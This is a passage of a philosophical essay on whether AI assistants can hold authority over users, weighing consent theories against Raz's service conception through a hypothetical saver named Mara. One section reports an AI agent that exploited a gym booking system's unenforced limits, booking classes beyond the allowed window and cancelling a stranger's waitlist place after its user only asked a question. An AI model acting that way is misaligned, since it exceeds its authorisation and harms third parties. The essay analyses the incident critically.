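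Owens first separates the power of command from an owner's control of property. An employer who owns a van can forbid an employee to drive it, or allow her to drive it only on certain conditions. A host can ask a guest to leave or to stay out of a room, but the guest does not expect to be given orders like a servant. Owning something does not give a person the right to make someone else do a day's work. Similarly, if a company that owns an app refuses to process gambling payments, Mara must accept the rule or use something else, but the company has no right to tell her how to spend her evening.

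The power of command also goes beyond an ordinary contract. A plumber has to do what he agreed to do, but he can refuse anything the contract doesn't cover. An employee agrees to accept duties that the boss will decide later. Owens points out that this difference does not depend on how much freedom someone has. A farmer's contract with a food company may fix almost every detail of his work in advance, while a farm employee may do more or less as she likes, though only as long as her employer allows it. Firms want this arrangement partly because, as the economist Ronald Coase argued, it would cost too much to renegotiate a contract every time a machine broke down or somebody was ill.

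Owens considers four ways an agreement might create this power. The first is simple choice. Someone who freely attends a funeral comes under its dress code, but someone who chooses to enter a club does not thereby give the porter a right to command him to put on a tie. The second is consent, which only lifts a duty and so cannot explain why an employee acquires one. The third, a promise, does create a duty, but a builder can promise to paint a house without agreeing to take orders. Owens therefore proposes a special kind of promise, which he calls the acceptance of agency. The employee promises to obey instructions within the scope of the job, and the employer takes over responsibility for what she does in obeying them.

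This depends on the shift of responsibility that let the soldier refer an angry car owner to his officer. Owens conjectures that a person can put someone else under an obligation just by declaring it only if he also assumes responsibility for her compliance. The employee keeps some responsibility. If her boss orders her to dismiss a colleague who may not deserve it, she is still responsible for how tactfully she breaks the news and for having joined the firm. If he tells her to drive the van at twice the speed limit, the order does not bind her, so she is responsible for the speeding herself. Owens admits that responsibility is less clear when a manager passes an order down, since employees do blame managers for firing them.

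Responsibility in this sense is different from having to pay. A client may have to accept a purchase that her lawyer made above the agreed price, but she is not to blame for it. Similarly, if the assistant handling Mara's bills paid the builder without her telling it to, she might have to bear the £480 loss even though the provider was at fault.

Owens's model of employment does not easily fit Mara's case. An employee who signs a delivery note is using her employer's rights in her employer's business, whereas Mara is using her own rights when she pays her electricity bill. To pay it as the provider's agent, she would first have to transfer to the provider the right to decide about the bill and then agree to carry out its decisions, which hardly anyone who sets up a savings app intends to do.

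There is also less reason for her to be under command. For Owens, a boss's authority depends partly on agreement, but it also has to serve the running of the firm, which would break down if all the employees followed their own judgement. He imagines a firm whose employees own it, appoint the managers and then have to obey them. Managers who give foolish orders wrong the employees as owners, but the orders still bind, and an employee who ignores them may wrong her colleagues. Owens applies the same reasoning to a state founded on agreement, so unlike Hobbes he thinks a sovereign can wrong the people who authorised him.

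Mara has no colleagues who depend on her obedience, though a husband who shares the bills might. She might have a duty to obey because in January she wanted protection from what she might do in June, but a block on large purchases could protect her without giving her a duty to obey anyone.

### Why a well-informed stranger has no authority over her

Suppose a retired accountant sits next to Mara on a train and sees her accounts on her phone. "Pay off the credit card before you save anything," he says. He is right, and he knows far more about money than she does. She would be sensible to listen, but she has no duty to obey him, and he may not take the phone and make the payment himself. According to the transfer account, this is because Mara has never given him any right to decide. Hobbes states the principle in chapter 21: there is "no Obligation on any man, which ariseth not from some Act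 of his own".

The explanation also applies to software. If Mara and her neighbour have identical copies of the same assistant, both copies can give equally good advice about Mara's money, but only hers may pay her bills, because she gave it that right.

In chapter 25, Hobbes distinguishes counsel from command, his terms for advice and directives. The accountant's advice is counsel because it appeals to Mara's good and not just to his own will. Someone who has covenanted to obey can be obliged to follow commands, but Hobbes thinks counsel creates no such obligation. He also says commands aim at the commander's own benefit, which is less convincing, because parents often give orders for their children's sake.

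The main strength of the transfer account is that it makes Mara's will matter in its own right, and not just as evidence of what is good for her. If her agreement were only evidence, a provider that could predict her interests accurately enough would not need to ask for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a modern version of this view to the philosophers A. John Simmons and Leslie Green. They hold that everyone has a right not to have others impose duties on her, and that only her own consent can waive that right.

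One objection is that people can then refuse authority for bad reasons. Mara could reject an excellent assistant because she dislikes its logo. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar objection about governments. It is more serious there because someone who rejects a just state may still enjoy benefits that other people pay for. Mara would mostly hurt herself by refusing, and it seems right that she should be free to make that mistake.

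More troublingly, Mara could agree for bad reasons. The transfer account requires a valid agreement, but it does not require the recipient to be good at using the right. If Mara gave control of her savings to the accountant's incompetent nephew, he would have the right to manage them as long as she stayed within Locke's limits.

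## Does accepting an AI service transfer any rights?

All Mara did in January was click a button marked "Agree and continue". Suppose the terms were thirty pages long and let the provider read her accounts, move her money, use her data to improve its products and change the service at any time. A court might hold her to those terms even if she never opened them. On the transfer account, however, the provider has only the rights she validly gave it, and courts can enforce obligations that people never agreed to in this stricter sense.

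### What makes consent valid

Most accounts of consent require that the person be competent to decide, know what she is agreeing to, agree voluntarily and intend to agree.

Competence is the ability to understand and make the decision in question. Mara is an adult who runs a household budget, so she easily meets this condition. A man having a manic episode might click the same button without being competent to hand over his savings, and a sign-up page would probably treat them both alike.

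How much Mara has to know is harder to say. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) hold in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that she needs to know enough about a proposed action to reach a well-considered decision. They see several obstacles. Companies keep their systems secret, and people often don't know when a company is using one on them. Some models are so complex that any explanation would be partial. Even a good technical explanation would leave out what data went into the model and how the company has built it into its other products.

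Requiring all of this for valid consent seems too strict, because hardly anyone could then consent to an AI service. Patients consent to operations without knowing how anaesthetics work, as long as they know what the surgeon will do and what might go wrong. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets a similar standard for power over the public: a reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell whether those in charge are exercising it properly, without having to understand every detail. By this standard, Mara can consent to the Friday transfers if the app explained them when she signed up. She probably hasn't consented to a use of her data disclosed only on page 19, and she can't have given informed consent to changes that the provider hasn't thought of yet.

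According to Stone and Mittelstadt, agreement is voluntary only if the person has reasonable alternatives. Mara could have used a spreadsheet or a different app, but she would have had no reasonable alternative if her employer paid wages only to people who used this one. A badly designed page can also interfere with her choice. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that mistake, fraud and duress can invalidate consent in European law, and that the EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces that seriously impair a free and informed choice.

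Hobbes would not have accepted this condition in full. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* he argues that where there is no government, a man who promises a ransom to save his life owes the money. Hobbes needed this result because, in his theory, people set up a sovereign out of fear. Anyone who thinks that Mara's consent would be worthless if she had nowhere else to go must reject this part of his theory.

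Intention matters most for the question of authority. A celebrity who signs a deed to her house, thinking it is an autograph book, has not sold the house. When Mara clicked, she meant to start using the app and to let it see and move her money, but she didn't mean to take on a duty to obey anyone. So even if she was competent, well informed and free to refuse, her click gave the provider some permissions but no authority to command her.

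### Does continued use count as consent?

By June, Mara has used the assistant for five months, and the provider might say that this use shows her agreement better than any click. Locke makes a similar argument about governments in section 119 of the *Second Treatise*. He says that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as he does so, whether he owns land there, takes lodgings for a week or just travels on the highway.

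David Hume answered this argument in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages has no free choice about leaving his country, so his staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Staying on board doesn't show that this man freely consents to the captain's rule.

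Mara chose to use an AI service, but not every user does. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that people may adopt AI agents slowly and without a deliberate choice, as companies add automated features to products people already use, such as Microsoft Office. A customer whose bank adds an assistant to its existing app is a little like the sleeping passenger, but she can usually switch the assistant off, which is much less drastic than jumping into the sea. Hume's reply applies more strongly to someone who cannot get her wages, prescriptions or benefits without going through an AI system.

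Doing nothing can be a sign of consent. A. John Simmons describes a chairman who announces that a meeting will move to another day and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they all knew what their silence would mean and could easily have objected. Suppose the provider emails Mara to say that the Friday threshold will fall from £400 to £250 and that she accepts this by continuing to use the service. If she read the email and could have kept the old threshold by replying, her silence may well be consent. If she never opened it, her continued use shows only that she still wants the service.

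Locke's account of tacit consent is too limited to give a provider authority over a user's decisions. He says in section 122 that living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make a man a member of that society, which takes an express promise. By analogy, using the app may commit Mara to its ordinary rules while she uses it, such as not sharing her login, but it wouldn't commit her to paying her bills in the order the assistant recommends.

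### Acceptance, accuracy and entitlement

Mara and ten million other customers may be happy with the service, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that many writers on technology mistake this kind of acceptance for legitimacy. They define legitimate power as power that someone is morally permitted to hold over others. They trace the confusion to social scientists who, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate when people believe that it is. People can be wrong about this, as with Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light.

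Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems. People scrutinize an institution less once it has become part of daily life, and they often assume a computer's decisions are objective. If Mara stopped thinking about the Friday transfers in February, her lack of complaints since then isn't much evidence that she endorses them.

They find a second confusion in work that treats accuracy, expertise, efficiency or fairness as the source of legitimacy. Following Lazar, they distinguish who may exercise power from how it should be exercised and for what ends. Like the accountant on the train, the skilled investor in their example isn't entitled to take over from an impulsive friend. An accurate and fair system may exercise power well, but its accuracy doesn't explain why this company should have that power. Defenders of the benefit account, including Raz,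 would dispute this, so the example supports the consent theorist without settling the argument.

Consent could explain who may exercise power, but Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that it can at best make low-risk or less consequential systems legitimate. They are writing about systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to admit to university or hold in jail before trial. A defendant can't choose a court that uses a different risk-assessment tool. A family's only option for a state school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so relying on consent would more often subject them to power they hadn't really agreed to. For such cases, Stone and Mittelstadt put more hope in democratic authorisation, in which the people subject to a system have an equal say over it.

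Their conclusion depends more on people's alternatives than on risk. People can validly consent to dangerous surgery. But going without a high-stakes service is usually unreasonable, so a person with only one provider has little real choice. If Mara could afford a human adviser and still preferred to let an AI system manage her pension, her consent might be valid even though a mistake could cost her a great deal. The same agreement from someone who could not afford the adviser would be less clearly valid.

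### Other people, and the cost of leaving

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) considers the common reply that anyone who dislikes an online service can leave. He focuses mainly on what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots.

One of Lazar's objections is that a user's consent can leave others worse off, as it can when people share data. Suppose enough of Mara's neighbours share their spending records for a lender to estimate how people like her spend. She is then exposed whether or not she shares her own. She may as well click "agree" and get the free budgeting tool, but her click shows only that she prefers being exposed with the tool to being exposed without it. Lazar concludes that consent given in these circumstances has no moral effect. He also doubts that individuals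 can consent one by one to power over goods that belong to a group, such as a healthy public debate.

Lazar also objects that, for most people, giving up all such services would be so hard that staying doesn't amount to consent. They could move from one service to another, but this helps only if the other one is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two awful services gives authority to neither. Judging whether an alternative is reasonable requires a standard for how such services should treat people, and that standard can't come from consent. Lazar adds that if a well-run competitor were enough to make staying voluntary, a badly run company could claim authority over its users because of the money and effort its competitor had put into behaving well, which would be odd.

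Even when people can easily leave, a company can make all the rules and refuse to negotiate them. Lazar thinks equals should not deal with one another this way. These arguments are strongest against platforms that govern relations among millions of people. A £200 limit on Mara's own purchases affects few others, although her husband would have grounds to complain if she let the provider read a joint account without asking him.

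The same difficulty arises under several versions of the social contract. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare AI in public governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. Hobbes looks for consent in a founding covenant, and Locke allows it to be tacit as long as people can leave. Rousseau requires citizens to take part in making the laws. Rawls asks what people would agree to under fair conditions, while Nozick accepts only actual voluntary agreements. Chung and Schiff find that current practice falls short on all five. Where people can't realistically opt out, they suggest replacing explicit consent with safeguards that approximate it, such as a period in which citizens can review and challenge new rules for an automated tax system before they take effect. This would probably make the system fairer, but a citizen who challenges a rule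 and loses still hasn't consented to it.

### Who would receive the right?

A transfer also needs someone to accept it. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that we can't make covenants with animals, because they don't understand our speech and so can't accept or transfer rights. This reason doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot. If Mara types "I give you the right to manage my savings", it can answer "I accept" and describe accurately what that would involve.

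But accepting a right takes more than a suitable reply. Someone who holds a right can waive it, and has a complaint if others violate it. If Mara deleted the assistant in June, the provider might have a complaint, but it's hard to believe the assistant would. The law is clearer than the philosophy. Rida notes that an AI agent has no legal personality in Europe, so it cannot be a party to a contract or a defendant. When an agent clicks "I agree" on a website, any consent comes from a person.

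In chapter 16, Hobbes says that things that cannot act for themselves, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, can have a representative, such as a rector, a master or an overseer. A bridge's overseer gets his authority to see to its upkeep from its owners or governors, not from the bridge. If AI systems are like bridges in this respect, then any right that Mara seems to give the assistant must go to someone who owns or governs it.

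The provider is the natural candidate to receive any right Mara transfers. It writes the terms, it can accept rights and owe duties, and it decides how the assistant behaves. Lazar supports this view in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, where he says that a relation between a person and a bot is, so far, really a relation with the people who design or deploy it, though generative AI may change this. But Mara may not have meant to give the provider anything. She might be comfortable with the assistant seeing what she spends on wine but horrified to learn that the company's staff can see it too. If she meant the right for the assistant alone, and the assistant cannot receive it, the right doesn't pass to the provider by default.

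Others treat the AI system only as an instrument. Chung and Schiff regard AI systems as mediators of political power, not moral agents, and Rida describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will. On this view, using an AI system may not transfer any rights. If Mara runs a freely available model on her own computer and writes the £400 rule herself, she has given up no more rights than someone who sets an alarm clock.

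The two views are more compatible than they seem. The software is an instrument in both cases, but who controls it differs. A provider that can rewrite the rules gains a new permission to deal with Mara's money, whereas if only Mara can rewrite them, there is no one to receive anything.

### The agent that cancelled a stranger's booking

Even a valid permission, given to the right party, covers only some acts. In August 2026 the Australian press reported on a man who had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he was Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, and was experimenting with OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks using other software. Bird's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not enforce its limits and, as Axios' *Tenacious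 AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports, booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym normally allowed.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel someone else's place, and in doing so removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo this, but it could not. He then had it write to the software supplier about the flaw, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

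Nearly all of these details come from Bird's own account. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, dates the incident to April and says that Bird later deleted his blog post without explaining why. The case is still a useful illustration even if some of the details are wrong.

Bird wanted a place in the class and had asked for help getting one, but he hadn't agreed to every way of getting it. He had only asked a question about the waiting list, and the agent treated it as a task. The same could easily happen to Mara if she asked her assistant whether she could pay less for electricity and it cancelled her contract.

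Bird also couldn't have authorised the cancellation, even if he had wanted to. Locke's principle is that nobody can give more power than he has, so Bird could let the agent give up his own place on the list but not a stranger's. Her place depended on an arrangement between her and the gym, and neither of them had agreed to let his agent interfere with it. A more carefully worded instruction would have made Bird's wishes clearer, but it couldn't have given the agent a right to cancel her place.

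For Hobbes, an act outside the actor's commission doesn't belong to the author, so the cancellation wasn't Bird's. But it is also hard to assign it to the software, for the same reasons that it is hard to give the software rights. The law has a related difficulty, because the three Australian computer offences that IBTimes UK identifies as possibly applicable all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. IBTimes UK reports no charges. Bird may still have been careless in giving the agent so much freedom, but that is a different kind of fault from having authorised what it did.

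### A smaller permission

A consent theorist can admit that accepting thirty pages of terms transfers very little and still defend a much narrower agreement. Suppose Mara permits the provider only to move up to £100 a week from her current account to her savings account until the end of December. She can understand this in a few seconds and refuse it without losing the rest of the app, and if she agrees, she undoubtedly means it.

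Other people may need to know about it too. Lazar (2022) gives the example of someone who lends her car while she is abroad. A neighbour who sees the borrower driving off has reason to stop him unless the borrower can show that she agreed, perhaps by having the keys. Rida describes a digital equivalent. Under the EU's updated rules on digital identity, a person's electronic wallet could hold a certificate showing that an agent may spend up to €100 on her behalf, and a shop could check it before accepting the order. The rules were still coming into use when Rida wrote in December 2025.

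A spending limit would not have protected the other gym member, because cancelling her place cost nothing. The permission has to restrict what the agent may do as well as how much it may spend. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, commented on the case the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) advises individuals to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and to have a person review and approve what they do.

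This advice makes consent more specific, but it also reduces an agent's value. The Indian Express describes research suggesting that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy, because an agent with too little seems less useful and one with too much makes them feel less free. Mara might as well do the job herself if she had to approve every step, but leaving every step open would mean she didn't know what she was agreeing to. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent choose among steps that it can undo and that affect only her, and to make it ask about the rest.

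Such a permission answers the worry about scope and most of the worry about information. It does less about the costs to other people, which can build up from millions of small, valid agreements. It also doesn't give the provider authority over Mara. For Lazar, authorising people to exercise power over us both permits their acts and enables them to give us reasons to do as they say. Hobbes uses the word more narrowly. Lazar imagines a town that appoints litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells you to pick up rubbish, he cannot show that he holds the office, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey. If page 19 of Mara's terms gave the provider a power to command her, that power would fail for much the same reason, since she wouldn't know that anyone had it.

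## When does benefit ground authority?

On the transfer account, an assistant that has never been wrong about Mara's bills still has no authority over her unless she gave it some. Joseph Raz thought authority usually comes from the good it does for the people under it. He called this view the service conception, set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He wanted to explain how it could ever be right for one person to subject her will to another's, and part of his answer is a reply to a philosopher who thought it never could be.

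### Wolff's challenge and Raz's reply

Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that individual autonomy and state authority are incompatible. For Wolff, an autonomous person takes responsibility for her actions by working out for herself what she ought to do. She may do what someone tells her if she agrees that it is right, but not just because he told her. Wolff also held that nobody can give up her autonomy, so he concluded that no state has legitimate authority. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that this argument applies however well a government behaves. Wolff did not infer that people must actively oppose the state.

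If Wolff is right, the quality of Mara's assistant makes no difference. On his view, she acts autonomously when she pays the electricity bill to avoid a £15 late fee, but if she pays only because the assistant told her to, she fails in her duty to think for herself, even if paying was right. Gur connects this worry to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's claim that the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority is that people lose their sense of responsibility.

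Raz accepted that a person should always act on her own judgement of what she ought to do, all things considered. But Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thought this included judgements about whose directives to follow. Some of Mara's reasons bear directly on the bill, such as the late fee and the balance in her account. Others concern how she should deal with reasons like these. For example, she may know that she is bad at keeping track of due dates and will do better sticking to the assistant's schedule than thinking about each bill. If she then pays on the scheduled day, she is still acting on her own judgement, much as she does when she keeps a promise or relies on a calculator.

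This is a good answer to the claim that obedience and autonomy are always incompatible. However, Gur argues that some tension remains, because Mara exercises one part of her autonomy by giving up another. She decides whom to follow but no longer decides about this bill. That loss may be trivial for an electricity bill but serious for a marriage, so Raz needed a way to tell such cases apart.

### Three principles

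The service conception has three main principles. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives Raz's wording for each.

The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that "already independently apply to the subjects of the directives" and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances. The assistant should therefore base its decisions on Mara's reasons. If it tells her to open the provider's own savings account because the provider earns more that way, it breaks this rule. Raz allowed some indirect considerations, such as the needs of a bureaucracy, as long as the authority acts mainly for its subjects' reasons. A provider could therefore make all its transfers on Fridays because its payment system works best then.

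The *normal justification condition*, which Raz called the normal justification thesis, is the usual test of whether someone has authority over another person. The subject must be "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him", other than the directives themselves, if he accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly. For Mara, this means comparing how well she would do by following the assistant's directives about her bills with how well she would do by deciding for herself when to pay them. The assistant can make mistakes and still pass the test if she would make more or worse mistakes on her own.

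The *independence condition* limits the first comparison to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. In some parts of life Mara mainly needs the right answer, but in others it matters more that she decides for herself, even if she gets it wrong.

Both conditions must hold, and Raz added that even then they may not be enough, because other moral considerations can count against an authority. If they are enough, the authority's directives give Mara pre-emptive reasons, which replace some of her own reasons instead of adding to them.

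### What counts as a benefit

In Raz's sense, a directive benefits a person if it helps her conform better to the reasons she already has, whether or not it brings her more money or pleasure. Suppose Mara has promised her mother £50 a month and keeps forgetting to send it. An assistant that gets her to pay makes her £50 poorer each month, but it benefits her because she had a duty to pay. If she stopped the payments on its advice so that her savings would grow faster, she would be richer but would conform less well to her own reasons.

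Mara need not know all her reasons. Raz thought that whether someone has a reason is a matter of fact and doesn't usually depend on what she believes. If Mara is paying too much tax because she has never heard of an allowance she could claim, she still has a reason to claim it. She also need not understand the reason to act well on it. Raz's 1986 wording uses "comply", but elsewhere he distinguished complying with a reason, which means doing what it requires because one understands it, from conforming to it, which means only doing what it requires. An authority helps people conform. Mara conforms if she files the claim on time, even if she couldn't explain the tax rules.

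This makes the test harder for an AI system than it looks. A provider can easily measure how much its customers save, but most of them have reasons unrelated to saving. If Mara spends £150 a month eating out with two old school friends, an assistant that cuts the bill to nothing may look very successful in the provider's data, even though it has ended those meals.

### How an assistant could do better than its user

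The most obvious way for an authority to meet the normal justification condition is to know more than the person it directs. The assistant can see every due date and interest rate at once, while half of Mara's are on papers in a drawer.

Steadiness can matter as much as knowledge. In January Mara knows she shouldn't buy a £260 coat, and she will still know it in the shop in June. A £200 limit helps because it holds when she is tempted, not because it gives her new information. This works only if the provider has no incentive to weaken the limit. A provider that took a commission from the shop would have a reason to suggest that she raise it.

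An assistant can also save Mara effort. She might choose an energy tariff just as well as the assistant if she spent an evening comparing forty of them, but she has better uses for the evening. A comparison between deferring and deciding for herself should include the time and effort that deciding takes, so an assistant that chooses no better than she would could still pass the test.

Finally, an authority can coordinate people. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about toys, but she has reason to want the club to run well, and it runs better when the board settles such questions for everyone. An AI system might similarly tell each household on a street when to charge its electric car so that the cars don't overload the local supply. No household could work out its own slot without knowing the others' plans, and the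 schedule is useful only if most of them follow it. Mara's savings assistant does little coordination of this kind, though it could perhaps stop her and her husband from both paying the water bill.

### Bills, investments, a brother and a career

Suppose Mara used to miss one bill in ten and has missed none since she started following the assistant's schedule. She therefore conforms better to her reasons for paying on time. The independence condition also holds, because it matters very little whether she personally chose Tuesday or Wednesday for the water bill. On Raz's view, the instruction "Pay the electricity bill today" may then bind her. But this authority covers only routine bills. If she is refusing to pay the builder until he finishes her fence, she has reasons that the schedule doesn't reflect, so the same argument doesn't support an instruction to pay him today.

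With investments, much depends on the user. If Mara sells in a panic whenever prices fall, she would probably do better with an assistant that keeps her money in a cheap, broad fund. A neighbour who manages pension funds for a living might do worse with the same assistant. Mara's values also matter. If she thinks it is wrong to profit from tobacco, an assistant that buys tobacco shares for her could earn higher returns and still serve her reasons badly. For most people, having a sound pension matters more than picking the funds themselves, so the independence condition usually holds. It is less clear that it holds for the decision about tobacco.

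Suppose that Mara's brother asks to borrow £2,000. The assistant, whose forecasts have been accurate, predicts that he is unlikely to repay it. She should take this seriously, and she should believe the assistant if it says that the loan would leave her unable to pay her rent. But whether to help him is part of her relationship with him. If she refuses because the assistant told her to, she has let it decide what kind of sister she is. Many people would rather make this decision badly than have someone else make it well, and the independence condition allows for that, though it doesn't rule out deferring to the assistant in every such case. If she had lent him money five times, and each time he had gambled it away and she had regretted it, she might reasonably care more about making the right decision than about making it herself.

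A career change is the hardest case for the assistant. Kirby quotes Raz's description of autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", who partly settle what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. If Mara leaves an office job to train as a nurse, some of her reasons for being a nurse will exist only because she chose it and came to care about it. An assistant could predict her salary, and perhaps her job satisfaction, but it could not find those reasons in advance. So it may not meet even the normal justification condition. If it does, the independence condition would probably still rule out its authority, because few decisions shape a person's life more.

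On this view, authority varies by subject and by person. The assistant may have authority over Mara's bills but not her career, and over her investments but not her neighbour's. Raz took the same view of governments. According to Gur, Raz doubted that people have a general obligation to obey all of a legal system's laws. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) considers the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma's complaint that the service conception sets no substantive limits on what an authority may do, and replies that Raz did set such limits, although reluctantly and equivocally.

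The Wharton experiment roughly illustrates how much the benefit of deferring depends on the person. Anyone who followed the faulty chatbot on every question would have scored around 50%, which is slightly better than the average person managed alone but much worse than someone who could get two-thirds of the questions right. The questions were about what to believe rather than how to act, but the same comparison applies to both. A provider that shows its assistant outperforms the average customer has therefore not shown that the assistant has authority over any particular customer.

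### Could Mara know?

In 2006, Raz added that someone can be an authority only if the people subject to their authority can know that the two conditions are met. He reasoned that following an authority should be a reliable way of acting better. If Mara couldn't tell good authorities from bad ones, she would follow a good one only by luck. Reasonable inquiry is enough, and how much is reasonable depends on the stakes.

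Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether the subject must actually believe that the authority is legitimate. The reply to Wolff seems to require this belief. If Mara has never judged that the assistant's directives are worth following, she isn't acting on her own judgement when she obeys them. But in his political writing, Raz upheld the authority of good governments over Nazis and religious extremists who would never accept it, however long they thought about it. Kirby argues that Raz must give up one of these positions. The choice is easier for a savings assistant than for a state. Other people need the government to control extremists, but hardly anyone needs the assistant to control Mara, so there is little harm in saying that it has no authority over her until she has good grounds to think it does.

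She can get such grounds fairly quickly for bills. Suppose she pays six bills a month on the assistant's schedule, and from January through May she pays all thirty on time. If she still had a one-in-ten chance of missing each bill, the chance of paying all thirty on time would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. So she has reasonable evidence that she does better by following the schedule.

Investments are far harder to judge by results. Suppose the assistant beats Mara's own choices by two percentage points a year on average, but the gap typically varies by ten points from one year to the next. The uncertainty in an average over *n* years is ten divided by the square root of *n*. A common rough standard is that the advantage should be twice as large as this uncertainty, which would take 100 years of results, longer than Mara has. She could instead rely on what others have found, such as research on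 low-cost funds or an independent test of the assistant on thousands of accounts. Raz had no objection to this, since he thought people rely partly on testimony to justify most of their beliefs.

If the provider replaces the underlying model, all of this evidence, including Mara's thirty bills paid on time, is about a system she no longer uses. She may not know that anything has changed. The new version may be better, but if she can't find out whether it is by reasonable inquiry, then on Raz's view its authority has lapsed, at least for now.

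Mara might have better evidence about the provider than about any one version of the assistant. A hospital's patients still have some grounds for trusting a new surgeon, because they know something about how the hospital hires surgeons. Mara could likewise have good grounds for following an updated assistant if the provider tested each version on cases like hers, told her what had changed and let her keep the old version for a while. She would also need to know whether the provider earned commission on the assistant's recommendations, since a change in its incentives could matter as much as a change in the model. Without this information, she could still check whether her bills were paid, but she would have little reason to treat the assistant's investment decisions as binding.

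### Placani's objections

Placani doubts that people can meet Raz's requirement even when nothing changes overnight. One of her objections depends on the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, where accepting it means acting as if it were true. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable but not act on this belief until he has checked, because a fall would be so bad. People can also accept what they don't believe, as scientists do when they work with a theory they doubt. Placani argues that the normal justification condition gives Mara a reason to act as if the assistant had authority, but no reason to believe that it does.

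Raz could reply that there is nothing further to believe. On his view, an assistant has authority over Mara's bills because she does better by treating its directives as binding and the independence condition is met. If she knows both conditions hold, she knows what makes it an authority. This reply seems adequate for anyone who already accepts the service conception, but it won't persuade those who think an assistant must do more than be useful to Mara to have a right to direct her.

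Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, also argues that a false belief can explain an action and may excuse it, but doesn't justify it. Suppose a faulty update causes the assistant to tell Mara to pay her credit card before her rent, and she complies because it has always been right before. She deserves little blame, but she wasn't justified in following the instruction, because it didn't in fact help her act on her reasons.

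Another objection concerns values that people can't compare. To apply the independence condition, Mara must weigh being right against deciding for herself. Raz replied that the two are often connected, but he conceded that in some cases they can't be compared, and that it is then undetermined whether the person is subject to the authority. Mara's career may well be such a case. Raz didn't say this, but the natural response for an AI system is to treat such a case as one where it has no authority. Mara can still take the assistant's advice, so she loses little by keeping the decision.

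The last objection is that Raz never fully explained "right reason", the standard an authority is supposed to help people meet. People with different values will apply different standards. Everyone agrees that paying a bill on time is better than paying it late, but a frugal customer and a sociable one could disagree about whether the assistant had helped after seeing the same year of restaurant bills. Placani adds that a directive doesn't include the reasons behind it, so Mara may be unable to tell whether it was a good one. She also draws on the legal philosopher Margaret Martin to argue that constantly checking whether an authority improves one's conformity to reason conflicts with setting the underlying reasons aside, as the authority requires. Mara can partly avoid this conflict by checking at intervals, for example by following the schedule without question for three months and then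 reviewing her bank statements.

### What is left for consent

Raz gave consent a very small role. Kirby quotes his view that consent to a government "imposes no duty and confers no right except those that exist independently anyway." A government that meets the conditions has authority without anyone's agreement, and agreement can't give authority to one that falls well short of them. Some critics thought that legitimate rule needs a special bond between rulers and subjects, which the service conception leaves out. Raz considered whether consent, or a sense of belonging to a community, could provide this bond. He allowed that consent can have value as an expression of trust, and that this value may be just enough to give authority to a government that almost meets the conditions.

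Consent probably can't do even this much for a savings app. Trust between citizens and a decent government is arguably good in itself, but it is hard to see what comparable good Mara creates by trusting a company with her Friday transfers. Her agreement still matters in a different way, because the provider needs her permission to touch her savings whether or not its directives bind her.

Kirby also treats consent as evidence. If authority requires the subject to have a reliable belief that following it serves her reasons, her considered agreement is good evidence that she has that belief. By this standard, Mara's click in January was very weak evidence, since she had no record to go on. If the provider asked her again in June, with five months of statements in front of her, her answer would be much better evidence.

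## Should an AI system's judgement replace the user's own?

Suppose Mara's assistant tells her to pay the electricity bill today, but she would rather wait until Friday because her wages arrive on Thursday. Raz thought that if the assistant really has authority over her bills, its instruction replaces her own reasons about timing, so she should pay rather than treat the instruction as one more consideration to weigh against her worry about running short. Philosophers have argued about this part of his theory for decades, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore recalls three formal debates with Raz about it in the 1980s.

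### Reasons not to act on other reasons

Raz distinguished two levels of reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something. For example, a £15 late fee is a first-order reason to pay a bill on time. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons. An exclusionary reason, in Raz's terms, is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons.

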